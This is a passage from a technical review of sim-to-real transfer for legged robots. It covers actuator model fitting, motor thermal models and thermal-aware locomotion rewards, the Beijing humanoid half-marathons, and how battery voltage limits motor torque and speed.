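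The team then fitted inertia, friction and damping for a small walking robot, the miniPi, and trained a policy on the result. Over ten runs of seven seconds each, the robot walked 1.64 metres on average, 46% farther than the 1.12 metres it managed with a policy trained on the default model. It strayed from its heading by 27° instead of 109°, a 75% reduction. These improvements are large, but the baseline was weak, because the default model left all three parameters at the simulator's standard values and neither policy was trained with domain randomisation. The team also trained only one policy on each model, and training runs can differ by chance. The experiment shows that measuring the actuator is much better than ignoring it, but did not test whether measuring it is better than domain randomisation.

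Both methods need to start the simulated robot in the same state as the real one. That's easy when the robot is hanging but hard when it's running, because its sensors don't directly measure body height or which feet are on the ground. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, avoided the problem by comparing overall statistics instead of matching the data moment by moment. They logged joint positions, joint velocities and policy outputs while Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, ran through four command sequences five times each. Then they ran the same commands in simulation and measured how much the two datasets differed.

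The team measured the difference in two ways. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Maximum mean discrepancy maps both sets of data into a space with more dimensions and compares their averages there. A search algorithm of the same type as PACE's then reduced the difference by adjusting eight parameters, two for joint friction and six for the knee's torque-speed limits. They measured the communication delay directly and set it to 5 milliseconds in the simulator.

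After one round of this and some retuning of the rewards, Spot's top speed rose from about 3.7 to 5.2 metres per second, compared with 1.6 for its standard controller. But at high speed both the old and the new policy had trouble pulling the leg forward quickly enough, which Miller and colleagues attribute to power supply limits that their model left out. They mention that the supply's dependence on temperature and charge could be fitted, but they didn't fit it. Bjelonic and colleagues ran into a similar limit when their ANYmal reached about 4 metres per second in simulation but only 3 in reality, because the battery could deliver no more than 32 amperes. Once friction and delay are modelled accurately, the electrical supply seems to be the next source of error, at least for robots that run.

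### Choosing between a learned and a physical model

Some actuators are too complex to model with a short equation. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studies a four-jointed arm that moves by inflating artificial muscles, which pull on tendons routed through the arm. Each muscle's force depends on its recent history, and the tendons' friction depends on the arm's posture. A physical model with 37 fitted parameters predicted the arm's motion much less accurately than the paper's actuator network did.

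The arm has no torque sensors, so the team couldn't train a network on measured torques as Hwangbo and colleagues had. Their network guesses a torque, the simulator works out where the arm would be 2 milliseconds later, and the difference from the recorded position serves as the training error. One equation relates the two errors:

position error = Δt² · M⁻¹ · torque error

Δt is the time step and M is the arm's mass matrix, which describes how a torque at one joint accelerates all of them. The team can use this equation to calculate gradients even if the simulator doesn't supply them. The equation also shows why training on positions can work better than training on torques calculated afterwards from the motion. Two torque errors of the same size can have very different effects on the arm, and only the position error accounts for that difference. Over one second of simulated motion, the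 position-trained network was 32% more accurate.

Policies trained this way caught a ball in a cup and returned table-tennis balls on the real arm. This required 1.4 hours of recorded motion, though 33 minutes was enough for simple reaching movements. Networks tend to be unreliable away from their data, so the team trained five and penalised the policy during training for moves on which they disagreed. Jerky policies did worse on the real arm, probably because the recordings contained mostly smooth motion.

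| Work | What the team fitted | Recording | Torque measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwangbo and colleagues | Network with about 2,400 weights | Under 4 minutes, feet touching the ground | Needed |
| Bjelonic and colleagues | 49 physical parameters | About 20 seconds, legs in the air | Not needed |
| Kovalev and colleagues | 3 physical parameters, or a network with about 1,200 weights | Motion of one motor under known loads | Not needed |
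| Miller and colleagues | 8 physical parameters | 20 runs on the ground | Not needed |
| Schneider and colleagues | Five networks | 1.4 hours of varied arm motion | Not needed |

Torque sensing used to be the main practical objection to learned actuator models. The remaining concerns are how much data they need and how they behave outside that data. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a cautionary example in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. Their 32 kg robot, Saturn Lite, has six legs and waterproof joints. With ordinary domain randomisation, it could walk backwards but fell when it walked forwards. The team recorded the backward walking, trained an actuator network on that data and used the network to train a new policy. The robot could then walk forwards on flat ground, a bit unsteadily, but couldn't climb stairs.

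Hu and colleagues suspect that the network failed on stairs because all its data came from walking backwards on flat ground. They also suspect that a network trained on one robot may not suit another of the same design. Both ideas are plausible, but they did not retrain the network on stair-climbing data or try it on a second robot. Other evidence on differences between robots is mixed. Bjelonic and colleagues could use one set of parameters for several ANYmals, with perhaps small errors from wear and firmware versions. But on a single robot, Tytan, the fitted damping of the four joints that swing the thighs varied nearly fivefold, from 0.17 to 0.83 newton-metre-seconds per radian.

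Accounting for dry friction in the lower-leg joints did get Saturn Lite up the stairs. The team measured this friction and found it about nine times as high as in the Unitree Go1, a common robot dog, though still only about 1% of the joint's maximum torque. Much of it came from the waterproofing, since removing the sealing rings cut friction by 70%. Ordinary randomisation had varied inertia, damping and motor strength, but not dry friction.

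When Hu and colleagues first added the measured friction to the simulator, the robot learned to stand still, perhaps because friction suppressed the small random movements it needed to learn to walk. Increasing the friction in small steps produced a policy that shook on the real robot. They finally drew the friction at random for each training run, from zero up to 1.2 times the measured value. This let the policy learn to move at low friction, while training at high friction prepared it for the real joints. The resulting policy walked steadily and managed stairs. The researchers expect it to tolerate wear as well, since wear changes friction, but they couldn't test that.

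For an ordinary electric joint, a physical model now looks like a better default than an actuator network. It needs less data and no torque sensor, and its errors are easier to trace. An engineer can also imitate a worn gearbox by raising the friction term τf by half and rerunning the simulation. An actuator network has no single weight for friction, so imitating a worn gearbox requires recording data from one. A network is worth using when a short equation can't describe the physics, as with artificial muscles.

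### A snapshot of one robot

Each of these models describes a robot as it was during the recording. A PACE recording lasts only 20 seconds, so it captures essentially one motor temperature, one battery charge and one degree of wear. Bjelonic and colleagues assume that temperature has only a mild effect during data collection, and they list the effects of temperature and ageing among the method's limitations. Schneider and colleagues have to collect new data and retrain regularly because the arm's tendons stretch and its printed parts wear and deform.

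A fit can look more certain than it is. Kovalev and colleagues repeated their three-parameter fit 25 times from different starting points and got a stiffness of 3.684 with a spread of only 0.013. The small spread shows that the optimiser finds the same answer in the same data every time. A recording from the same motor an hour later, when it was warm, might give a different answer with an equally small spread.

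The PACE equation makes it fairly easy to work out how each hardware condition would change a new fit. Heat is the least obvious case. If warm magnets produce 5% less torque per ampere, the firmware still reports the intended torque, so the joint seems to accelerate too slowly for that torque. To match the slower motion, the fit raises its estimates of inertia, damping and friction by about 5% each, although the leg is no heavier.

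| Condition | What changes in a new PACE fit | What the fit misses |
|---|---|---|
| Motor heat | Inertia, damping and friction rise together if torque per ampere falls; thinner grease lowers damping | How the temperature develops over time, which takes a separate thermal model |
| Battery voltage | None of the 49 parameters; the torque limit inside "sat" falls at high speed | Voltage drops that one leg causes for another |
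| Joint wear | Friction and damping | Backlash, which has no parameter |
| Sensor drift | The joint offset b | Drift in the IMU, because the fit uses only joint encoders |
| Carried load | Inertia and offset, if the load is on a moving limb | A load on the trunk, which the rig holds still |
| Command delay | The shared delay | Delays that vary from one command to the next |

Low voltage is the easiest condition to overlook here. PACE uses gentle movements, no faster than two swings per second on ANYmal, which rarely approach the torque limit. An engineer could therefore repeat the recording with a nearly empty battery and get the same 49 values. The six torque-speed parameters that Miller and colleagues fitted for Spot would differ at low voltage, but the values they found reflect whatever charge the battery had during those runs.

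An outdated model doesn't always make a controller fail. Hwangbo and colleagues report that all their policies kept working, unchanged, for more than three months while the robot wore down, gained about 2 kg of equipment and received a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. They had trained the policies on 30 versions of the robot with different masses and dimensions, which probably helped with the added weight. Tytan, whose policy had no such variation in training, walked 6.1 km on a running track while its battery went from 98% to 5%. Its motors must have warmed up too. A single fixed model can therefore be good enough for a whole battery charge of steady walking on level ground. But such walking needs much less than the maximum torque, and a robot that stumbles on a staircase may need all of it.

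Accurate identification also removes some of the safety margin. Bjelonic and colleagues consider it an advantage to leave out dynamics randomisation, because the policy can then exploit the robot's real dynamics, for instance by walking with straighter knees, which uses less energy. But that policy was never trained on a joint with more friction or a longer delay than the robot had on the day of the recording. The two approaches could be combined by randomising each parameter around its fitted value, over a range set by how much heat, wear and other conditions change it. Hu and colleagues did roughly this for friction, although they chose the range to make training work, not from measurements of worn joints.

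Another option is to update the model while the robot works. Bjelonic and colleagues suggest tracking temperature and wear with a single scale factor on inertia and damping. This factor would capture a loss of torque per ampere quite well, because that loss raises both by the same proportion. It would work less well if one knee were much hotter than the other joints, and it wouldn't reflect a low battery until the commanded torque exceeded what the motors could produce.

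## Motor heating

On a walking robot, one knee can easily run much hotter than the other joints, because a motor's heat grows with the square of its torque. The copper windings lose power equal to the current squared times their resistance, and torque is proportional to current. On the Unitree Go2 robot dog, Ségas and colleagues measured this loss at 0.494 watts per newton-metre squared for the hip and thigh joints. A thigh motor that supplies 10 newton-metres produces about 49 watts of heat, and one that supplies 20 produces about 198. A robot standing still in a crouch does no mechanical work, but its motors still heat up.

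Because heating rises with the square of torque, uneven loads produce more heat than even ones. Two thigh motors that supply 10 newton-metres each produce about 99 watts of heat between them. If one motor supplies all 20, the total doubles, and all of it goes into that motor. Loads that vary over time have a similar effect. A motor that alternates equally between 20 newton-metres and zero heats up like one that supplies a steady 14, although its average is only 10.

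Copper's resistance rises by about 0.39% per kelvin, so a winding at 80 °C loses about 22% more power as heat than one at 25 °C for the same torque. The extra heat warms the winding further, which raises its resistance again.

The Go2 shuts down when a single motor reaches about 86 °C, so how the robot distributes its load matters more than the total, and a policy trained only to save energy can still overheat one joint. Other robots reduce torque instead of shutting down. The trade publication DIGITIMES reports that overheating protection can cut a humanoid joint's maximum torque by 40% or more. Reducing torque works reasonably well for an arm bolted to a table, but a walking robot needs its torque to stay upright.

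### A thermal model of a robot dog

To predict when a motor will overheat, one needs to know how heat leaves it as well as how much it produces. Ségas and colleagues modelled the Go2 as thirteen lumps, or nodes, each with a single temperature. Twelve are the motors and the thirteenth is the body. Each motor follows an energy balance:

C·dT/dt = Q − g_air(T − T_air) − Σ g_n(T − T_n) − g_body(T − T_body)

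C is each motor's heat capacity, 421 joules per kelvin, and Q is the heat produced. Each g is a conductance, the watts that flow per degree of temperature difference, and the sum runs over neighbouring motors. Engineers call this an RC network because the same equations describe a circuit of resistors and capacitors.

The heat Q has three sources. The largest is usually winding loss, which rises with temperature because copper's resistance does. Friction adds 0.244 watts for each radian per second of motor speed, and the drive electronics add 1.9 watts per motor even at rest. The calf motors have an extra gear stage, so they need less motor torque for the same joint torque and produce about a quarter of the heat. In the model, 29% of their winding loss goes straight to the body.

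| Path | Conductance (watts per kelvin) |
|---|---|
| Hip motor to air | 0.079 |
| Thigh or calf motor to air | 0.180 |
| Calf motor to the thigh motor beside it | 0.335 |
| Hip motor to thigh motor | 0.040 |
| Hip motor to body | 0.080 to 0.114 |
| Thigh motor to body | 0.067 to 0.217 |
| Body to air | 6.3 |

The values for heat loss to the air apply to a robot standing still. Walking at 1 metre per second raises them by 50% at the front legs but only about 35% at the rear legs, which move in the wake of the front ones. The hips sit deep in the trunk and lose heat to the air less than half as well as the thighs do. The calf and thigh motors are adjacent and exchange heat easily, so a calf motor under heavy load also warms the thigh motor. Leaving this heat exchange out of the model sharply reduced its accuracy.

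The team fitted the model to two recordings of one robot, each more than four hours long. In the first, the robot walked without a load at speeds from 0.4 to 1.3 metres per second and stood in several poses, some with its front or back legs splayed by an extra 5 cm. In the second, it carried 5 kg, which the team moved forwards, backwards and sideways between walks to load the legs unevenly. Each recording ended with 90 minutes of cooling.

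Temperatures alone can't determine the model's parameters, because doubling every heat source, capacity and conductance would leave the temperatures unchanged. So the team also measured the power drawn from the battery and split it into idle power, winding loss and mechanical work. At rest, only the idle power remains, which was 43.9 watts. By comparing the same splayed pose cold and hot, the team estimated that winding resistance rises by 0.35 ± 0.11% per kelvin, so they used the textbook value for copper, 0.393%. They then fitted the other 19 of the 22 parameters to the temperatures.

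Fitted to temperatures alone, the same model gave an idle power of 18 watts and a temperature coefficient for copper of less than half the true value. It also predicted new recordings less accurately. PACE has a similar ambiguity, so its gains must be known in advance.

The model's typical error across the twelve motors averaged less than 1 °C over 21 recordings that the team had not used for fitting, and it was at most 1.25 °C on any one recording. The recordings included a second Go2, learned gaits, loads up to 10 kg and ten runs that ended in thermal shutdown. Nine recordings had helped the team choose which connections to include in the model, but the error on the other twelve was still only 0.97 °C. This is a very good result for a model with so few parameters. The model predicts temperatures from recorded torques and speeds, so a forecast also needs a good estimate of how the robot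 will walk. The team also kept the robots indoors, away from wind and direct sun, either of which could change the cooling considerably.

### Why a reward on temperature teaches little

Penalising hot motors is a poor way to train a gait that keeps them cooler, because motors warm up slowly and reinforcement learning can only connect an action with rewards that follow soon after it.

A clumsy gait that puts an extra 10 watts of heat into one motor adds 200 joules over a 20-second episode. At 421 joules per kelvin, that warms the motor by the half degree mentioned earlier. If the robot kept walking this way, the motor would eventually run roughly 20 °C hotter, using up a large part of the robot's thermal margin. But the penalty has hardly changed by the end of the episode, and random differences in starting temperature can easily hide a half-degree rise.

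Penalising the rate of heating doesn't fully solve this, because the reward then depends on the motor's starting temperature as well as on how the robot walks. A cold motor warms quickly under almost any gait, and a motor near its final temperature barely warms even under a bad one.

Ségas and colleagues instead penalise the temperature the motor would eventually reach, its thermal steady state. The derivation is easiest for a single motor in air at 25 °C. Let P be its winding loss at that temperature, α the temperature coefficient of copper and g the total conductance to the surroundings. Ignoring friction and electronics, the balance is:

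C·dT/dt = P(1 + α(T − 25)) − g(T − 25)

At the steady state the left side is zero, and solving for the temperature rise gives:

T − 25 = P/(g − αP)

A rise of about 20 °C for 10 watts corresponds to a conductance of roughly 0.5 watts per kelvin. With that value, an initial loss of 10 watts leads to a rise of 22 °C. Doubling the torque increases the initial loss to 40 watts and the rise to 117 °C, more than five times as much, because copper's resistance increases as it heats, which adds to the loss. Heat capacity affects only how long the motor takes to reach its final temperature. In this case, the first two-thirds of the rise takes about 14 minutes.

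The model of the full robot uses thirteen such equations instead of one. Because each is linear in the temperatures, a computer can solve them together in microseconds, at every simulation step for every robot. The inputs are each joint's squared torque and its speed, averaged over about a second. A change of gait therefore affects the predicted temperatures within about a stride, soon enough for the training algorithm to connect the temperature change to the gait.

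The reward then has to depend mainly on the hottest motors. The team rescales each predicted temperature so that 40 °C or less becomes 0 and 80 °C becomes 1. They raise the twelve numbers to the 20th power, average them and take the 20th root. If one motor is predicted to reach 80 °C and the others 50 °C, the result is 0.88. If all twelve are predicted to reach 60 °C, the result is only 0.5, although the average temperature is higher. A policy can therefore reduce the penalty by moving load from a hot joint to cooler ones. Penalising the differences between motors would not work as well, since the policy could reduce those differences by heating the cool motors.

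The penalty always assumes air at 30 °C. It also uses the commanded walking speed rather than the measured one. This is presumably because the model predicts better cooling at higher speeds, so a policy could otherwise lower its penalty by walking faster than commanded. The team switched the penalty on only after 5,000 rounds of training, when the robot could already handle stairs and slopes.

### From 19 minutes to a full battery

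The team tested the resulting policy against a baseline without the penalty, with one run for each policy and task:

| Task | Policy | Room | What ended the run | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor, 5 kg load, 1 m/s | Baseline | 22 °C | Overheating after 19 minutes | 1.1 km |
| Flat floor, 5 kg load, 1 m/s | Thermal policy | 26 °C | Empty battery after 174 minutes | 10.0 km |
| Factory circuit, no load | Baseline | 23 °C | Overheating after 111 minutes | 25 laps, 6.2 km |
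| Factory circuit, no load | Thermal policy | 25 °C | Empty battery after 193 minutes | 47 laps, 11.2 km |

The thermal policy ran in a warmer room than the other policy in both tests, so the comparison slightly understates its advantage. Its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown temperature with the 5 kg load and 22 °C below it on the circuit, which included a staircase with 19.5 cm steps. With the load, the robot also drew 142 watts, compared with 244 under the other policy.

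Most of the saving probably comes from posture. The baseline walked in a crouch, while the thermal policy kept the robot upright on straighter legs. The torque on a knee is roughly the force on the foot times the horizontal distance from the knee to the line of that force, and straightening the leg shortens that distance. The reward didn't specify this posture, and the team had removed its term for body height.

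The trade-off is slightly worse speed control on stairs. In simulation, the policy's speed error there was 18 to 19% higher than the baseline's, a difference of about 0.02 to 0.03 metres per second at a commanded speed of 0.8. It followed its path up slopes more accurately than the baseline, and at least 99.7% of the simulated robots crossed each type of terrain without falling. An extra two and a half hours of walking seems worth the small loss of accuracy on stairs.

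It is less clear how much of the improvement needs a thermal model. The team also trained a baseline with a plain penalty on squared torque, set as high as possible while still letting the policy learn to walk on every terrain. In simulation with a 5 kg load and air at 30 °C, the hottest motor was on track to reach 131 °C with the ordinary baseline, 80 °C with the torque penalty and 72 °C with the thermal policy. The simple penalty achieved most of the reduction and lost about as much speed accuracy on stairs as the thermal policy did. But 80 °C leaves only 6 °C of margin, and the thermal policy's predicted temperature was 4.6 °C higher on the real robot with the load than in simulation. The simple penalty might have been just enough, but the team didn't test it on the real robot.

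The thermal policy also receives no temperature reading, so it walks the same way whether its motors are at 30 °C or 80 °C. It can't adjust if its motors are already hot when a job starts, or if the weather is hot. The 14 °C margin was for a room at 26 °C, and a workshop at just under 40 °C would probably use it up. The team plans to add a governor that lowers the commanded speed when the model predicts overheating.

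### Giving the policy its temperatures

Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, took the more direct route and added the twelve motor temperatures to the policy's inputs. Their robot was the Unitree A1, a smaller robot dog, and they set the limit at 60 °C. The reward penalises a motor whenever it breaks this condition:

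dT/dt ≤ γ(T_max − T)

The right side is the heating rate allowed at the present temperature, and γ is a constant. A cool motor is allowed to heat up quickly, a motor at 60 °C must not heat up any further, and a motor above 60 °C must cool down. Control engineers call this kind of condition a control barrier function.

Qian and colleagues also had to work around how slowly motors heat up. Their episodes last 20 seconds, which is too short for a cold motor to get near the limit, so they started the simulated motors at temperatures from well below 60 °C to 10 °C above it. They also added off-centre loads and steady pushes to make overheating likely.

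The real A1, carrying 3 kg on its back and commanded to walk at 1 metre per second, walked for 7 minutes under a policy trained without the temperature reward before its front-left knee motor overheated. With the reward, it walked for more than 26 minutes, until its battery ran out, with every motor still below 60 °C. The tests took place outdoors and the motors started at different temperatures, but that probably can't explain a fourfold difference. However, 26 minutes may not be long enough for the motors to reach a steady temperature, so a robot with a larger battery might still have overheated.

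This policy also learned to stand taller, and in simulation it supported the same weight with less torque. The team reports that this cautious posture limited the robot's mobility and hindered it on steep slopes and stairs. The policy stood taller even when its motors were cool, so it may have made little use of its temperature inputs. It's hard to tell, because the team didn't train a version with the same reward and no temperature inputs.

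Some of the same researchers then tried to get both kinds of behaviour by using two networks. Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, first trained an ordinary walking policy for varied terrain and froze it. A second network, the residual policy, receives the motor temperatures and adds a correction to each joint target:

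target = reference angle + output of the walking policy + correction

One penalty keeps the corrections small. Another penalises heating, and its weight is very small while a motor is cool but grows exponentially above about 50 °C. When the motors are cool, the second network therefore does best by making almost no corrections, and the robot walks much as it did before.

The team tested this on simulated stairs and 20° slopes, with 300 trials per terrain and a 3 kg load. When the motors started at 30 °C, the combined policy did nearly as well as the ordinary one. When they started at 58 °C, the ordinary policy overheated in about 70% of trials and the combined one in fewer than 10%. However, from this hotter start, the combined policy strayed from the planned path in about 70% of trials on stairs and 45% on slopes. Wan and colleagues say it lets the robot turn away from its heading when a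 motor is warming too fast, because this slows the heating.

That solution makes sense for the motors, but a robot that veers sideways because its knee is hot may be no safer for anyone on the stairs than one that shuts down. In ISO 21448's terms, the hot motor is still a triggering condition, and training has only changed the robot's reaction to it.

On the real A1, the combined policy completed a 650-metre outdoor route with slopes, cobblestones and stairs in about 13 minutes. The ordinary policy overheated after about 5 minutes, less than halfway round. But the combined policy kept every motor below 50 °C, so the motors never reached the temperatures at which the simulated robots veered off the stairs. To see that behaviour on hardware, the team would have had to start the robot hot or make it walk for longer.

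The Go2's thermal policy is a single network, and it climbed a staircase 47 times on one battery, although Wan and colleagues argue that a single network can't learn both agile and heat-saving movement. When they trained one on difficult terrain with their temperature reward, the simulated robot ended up standing still. They had to finish the network's thermal training on nearly flat ground, and the robot then fell going down stairs on the outdoor route. The difference may lie in the reward, because a penalty on predicted steady states gives the network a clear signal on any terrain and at any starting temperature. It could also lie in the robot or the strength of the penalty, since no one has tried both rewards on the same machine.

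For a robot that does steady work, the steady-state reward is better supported by evidence and does not require changing the policy's inputs. A temperature input could help more when the work is uneven, for instance when a robot with cool motors has a short, steep climb ahead. A designer can combine the two.

### The Beijing half-marathons

Humanoids have the same problem on a larger scale, and two road races in Beijing have shown it in public. The first, in April 2025, covered 21.1 km and included slopes of up to 9°, gravel and grass. Bloomberg's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) reports that 21 robots started and four finished within the four-hour limit. *70% of humanoids fail to finish world's first humanoid half-marathon* (Ngo, 2025) and China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) both list six finishers, probably because they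 include robots that finished after the limit.

Ngo lists overheating among the main reasons robots dropped out, along with breakdowns and mechanical failures, and mentions that some teams sprayed their robots with water to cool them. It is unclear from these reports how many robots stopped because of hot motors. Bloomberg describes smoke coming from one robot's head, away from the leg motors, and several other robots fell over near the start.

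The winner, Tiangong Ultra, finished in 2 hours and 40 minutes. TechNode's *Beijing hosts world's first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025) reports that the robot's maker credited an air-cooling system with helping to control joint overheating. In CGTN's *Robot Tiangong Ultra wins world's first humanoid half-marathon* (2025), a spokesman listed heat resistance among the improvements to the joints. The robot also needed three battery changes, so even with cooled joints it was limited by its battery, much like the Go2 with its thermal policy.

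A year later, more than 100 teams entered. The winner was Lightning, a humanoid from the phone maker Honor. It finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, over three times as fast as Tiangong Ultra and quicker than the human record of about 57 minutes. Honor engineer Du Xiaodi told the Associated Press, in *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026), that the robot had a powerful liquid-cooling system, largely developed in-house. *Development of Integrated Liquid Cooling Joint Actuators for Humaniod Robot Applications*, from the AMDT Lab, reports that the 2026 Tiangong also used liquid cooling.

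In the thermal model, liquid cooling raises the conductance g, which lowers the motor's steady-state temperature and makes it cool faster after a sprint. Water flowing at one litre per minute carries away about 70 watts for every degree it warms up, while a Go2 thigh motor in still air loses 0.18 watts for every degree it is hotter than the air. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because heat still has to get from the winding into the liquid and from the liquid into the air, but the difference shows why pumping a little liquid past a motor can help so much. Ségas and colleagues note that liquid cooling also adds mass, power consumption and cost.

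Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, says in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) that motors have long been good enough for short runs, but that over longer distances "the cooling is the bottleneck". Ding also concludes that hardware is no longer the limit. That may be true of a liquid-cooled racing robot, but an ordinary robot dog carrying 5 kg on its back overheated in 19 minutes in 2026. We also cannot attribute the whole improvement to cooling, because Lightning also had long legs, light shins and feet, and large hip and knee motors, and no team seems to have published motor temperatures from either race.

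Which joint overheats depends on the event. In August 2026, the humanoid Tien Kung Omni won a 400-metre race with its hands held up near its face. Its developers had planned a human-style arm swing, but training in simulation produced this posture instead. In *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), Han Gang, who works on the robot's motion control, told the Global Times that fast arm swings load and heat the shoulder joints, while in a half-marathon the hips need more attention. A maker who tests a humanoid only in short sprints could therefore overlook heating in the hips.

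A policy trained on well-cooled motors also depends on the cooling working as well as it did in training. A flow sensor can detect a pump failure. On a hot afternoon, though, the pump may work as specified and still remove less heat, because the liquid can't get cooler than the air around the robot. The policy would keep commanding the same torque.

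## Battery voltage

Once Ségas and colleagues had stopped the Go2 from overheating, its battery became the limiting factor. A battery affects a robot well before it runs out, because its voltage falls as it discharges. The lower voltage shrinks the motors' torque-speed envelope, the combinations of torque and speed they can deliver.

### How voltage limits torque and speed

Once the current in a motor has settled, the motor equation reduces to

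V = R·i + ke·ω

Here R·i is the voltage across the winding and ke·ω is the counter-voltage. Replacing i with τ/kt gives the highest speed at which the motor can produce a torque τ:

ω_max = (V − R·τ/kt)/ke

At a given battery voltage V, the maximum torque a motor can produce falls in a straight line from kt·V/R at standstill to zero at the no-load speed, V/ke. The drive electronics usually cap the current well below what the motor could draw at standstill, so the maximum torque is constant at low speeds and follows the line only at higher speeds. When the voltage drops, the maximum torque at low speeds stays the same but starts to fall at a lower speed. A robot with a low battery can therefore still lift its usual load slowly.

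Suppose a fast step requires a torque that uses 15 V across the winding. With the battery at 50 V, 35 V remain for the counter-voltage. At 42 V, 27 V remain. The battery voltage has fallen by 16%, but the top speed at that torque falls by 23%, because the torque still uses 15 V and the full 8 V drop reduces the voltage left for the counter-voltage. If the torque used 30 V, the top speed would fall by 40%.

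The loss of torque at a given speed can be even larger. If the leg has to keep moving at the speed where back-EMF takes up 35 V, a drop in battery voltage from 50 V to 42 V cuts the voltage left for the winding from 15 V to 7 V, which reduces the torque by more than half.

A hot motor has an even lower top speed. At 80 °C, the winding has a higher resistance, so the same torque takes about 18 V. The top speed at 42 V is then 32% lower than for a cold motor at 50 V.

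### Discharge, sag and brownout

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* lists a maximum battery voltage of 58.8 V and a typical running time of about 90 minutes, so the battery discharges slowly and its voltage barely changes from one step to the next.

Voltage sag is much faster than discharge. A battery has internal resistance, so its voltage drops when the motors draw a large current, and mostly recovers within seconds once they stop. Sag gets worse as the battery discharges. For example, a battery with an internal resistance of 0.2 ohms and a resting voltage of 50 V drops to 40 V when it supplies the 2 kilowatts a robot needs to jump, at a current of 50 amperes. If the resting voltage has fallen to 44 V, the motors need more current for the same power, which causes more sag, and the voltage drops to about 31 V. The 6 V difference at rest grows to about 9 V during the jump, so resting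 voltage is a poor guide to how the robot will perform.

If the voltage falls far enough, the electronics reset. This is called a brownout, and it is worse than a weak motor because the robot loses control of all its joints at once, possibly in mid-air. Stopping the robot when its charge is low doesn't prevent every brownout, since a violent enough movement can cause one even when the battery has plenty of charge. No part has failed in that case, but if the maker permits the movement, the policy has a functional insufficiency because it commands more power than the supply can deliver.

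### Training inside the envelope

The standard file that describes a robot to a simulator lists one maximum torque and one maximum speed for each joint. A simulated joint can therefore produce full torque at full speed, and a policy can learn to use this combination, which the real motor can't reach.

Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, measured how much this reduces performance on Hound, a 45 kg robot dog built at KAIST in South Korea. During training, they clipped every torque command to the motor's operating region, which they derived from the voltage equation above and a peak torque. Hound's hip and knee motors share an axis, so the knee motor's speed depends on how both joints move. The simulator therefore had to convert each command from joint to motor, clip it and convert it back.

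The policy trained this way ran at 6.5 metres per second on a treadmill, a record at the time for a legged robot with electric motors. A policy trained without the clipping also reached 6.5 in simulation, but on the real robot it reached only 4.5 and fell at 5. The team raised the treadmill's speed in steps of 0.5 metres per second and counted a speed as reached if the robot held it for ten seconds. Up to about 3.5 metres per second, the two policies transferred to the robot about equally well because their commands stayed inside the envelope, so a test at walking speed would not have revealed the problem.

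With clipping, the policy also learned to give fewer commands beyond the envelope, because these produced no extra torque but still incurred the reward's penalty for abrupt changes in the commands.

However, the operating region applied to only one voltage. Shin and colleagues charged the motor battery to 81 V and randomised the robot's mass, inertia and centre of mass in training, but not the battery voltage. A policy that runs at the edge of the operating region for a full battery will be outside that region once the battery has partly discharged.

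Hound's record has since fallen. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, report 13.2 metres per second on a treadmill for BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg robot dog. They also found the straight-line envelope too generous at high speed. In a three-phase motor, the current that produces torque also induces a second voltage, at right angles to the first, that grows with both speed and current. The supply has to cover both:

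v_d² + v_q² ≤ V_limit²

Here v_q is the voltage in the equation at the start of this section, v_d is the second voltage, and V_limit is the part of the battery voltage that the drive can use. In simulation, a policy trained with a rectangular envelope reached 11.0 metres per second, one trained with the straight line reached 11.7, and one trained with the refined curve reached 12.4. The team didn't repeat this comparison on the robot.

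The second voltage also affects braking. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VRA* that a large braking current at high speed induces so much of this voltage that little voltage is left to drive the current. Braking is weak at first and gets stronger as the motor slows. The simple model instead predicts that a motor can brake harder than it can accelerate, because the counter-voltage helps drive the current during braking. A robot that has to stop a fast-swinging leg may therefore have less torque than that model suggests.

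Zhang and colleagues also observed what happens when commands exceed the available voltage, using a wheeled, four-legged robot whose joint positions and speeds they limited. With a standard method that ignores voltage, the joints oscillated near those limits and the robot failed some tasks, including standing on two legs while moving the other two. The robot completed the same tasks with the team's own method, which calculates every millisecond what accelerations the voltage allows. The learned policy was the same in both cases and had no information about the limits.

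### What held Spot back

Even an accurate model of a motor's operating limits doesn't include the limits of its power supply. Miller and colleagues at the RAI Institute attribute the slow leg swing of their fast-running Spot to "power distribution limits." That points to the supply rather than the motors, but it could refer to either the battery or the electronics between the battery and the motors.

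The supply probably limited Spot's top speed of 5.2 metres per second, but Miller and colleagues didn't test this directly. They describe the slow leg swing in a test at a commanded 4 metres per second. Training commands also went no higher than 5.5, so the policy had no practice at running much faster than 5.2. Tao and colleagues seem to be mistaken in crediting the Spot study with modelling battery voltage.

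RAI Institute later modelled the power system of another robot, its jumping bicycle, from motor torque to battery voltage. In a 2025 review of its work, the institute reports that this and other measurements, such as how the wheels bounce, significantly narrowed the sim-to-real gap, but it doesn't give a separate figure for the battery.

### One battery for all the joints

To train a PM-01 humanoid to jump up to a set of monkey bars, swing along them and jump down, Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, modelled how effort at any joint lowers the voltage for all of them. Their simulator updates the battery voltage at every time step:

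V_next = V + (Δt/T)·(V_target − V), where V_target = V_nom − k·S

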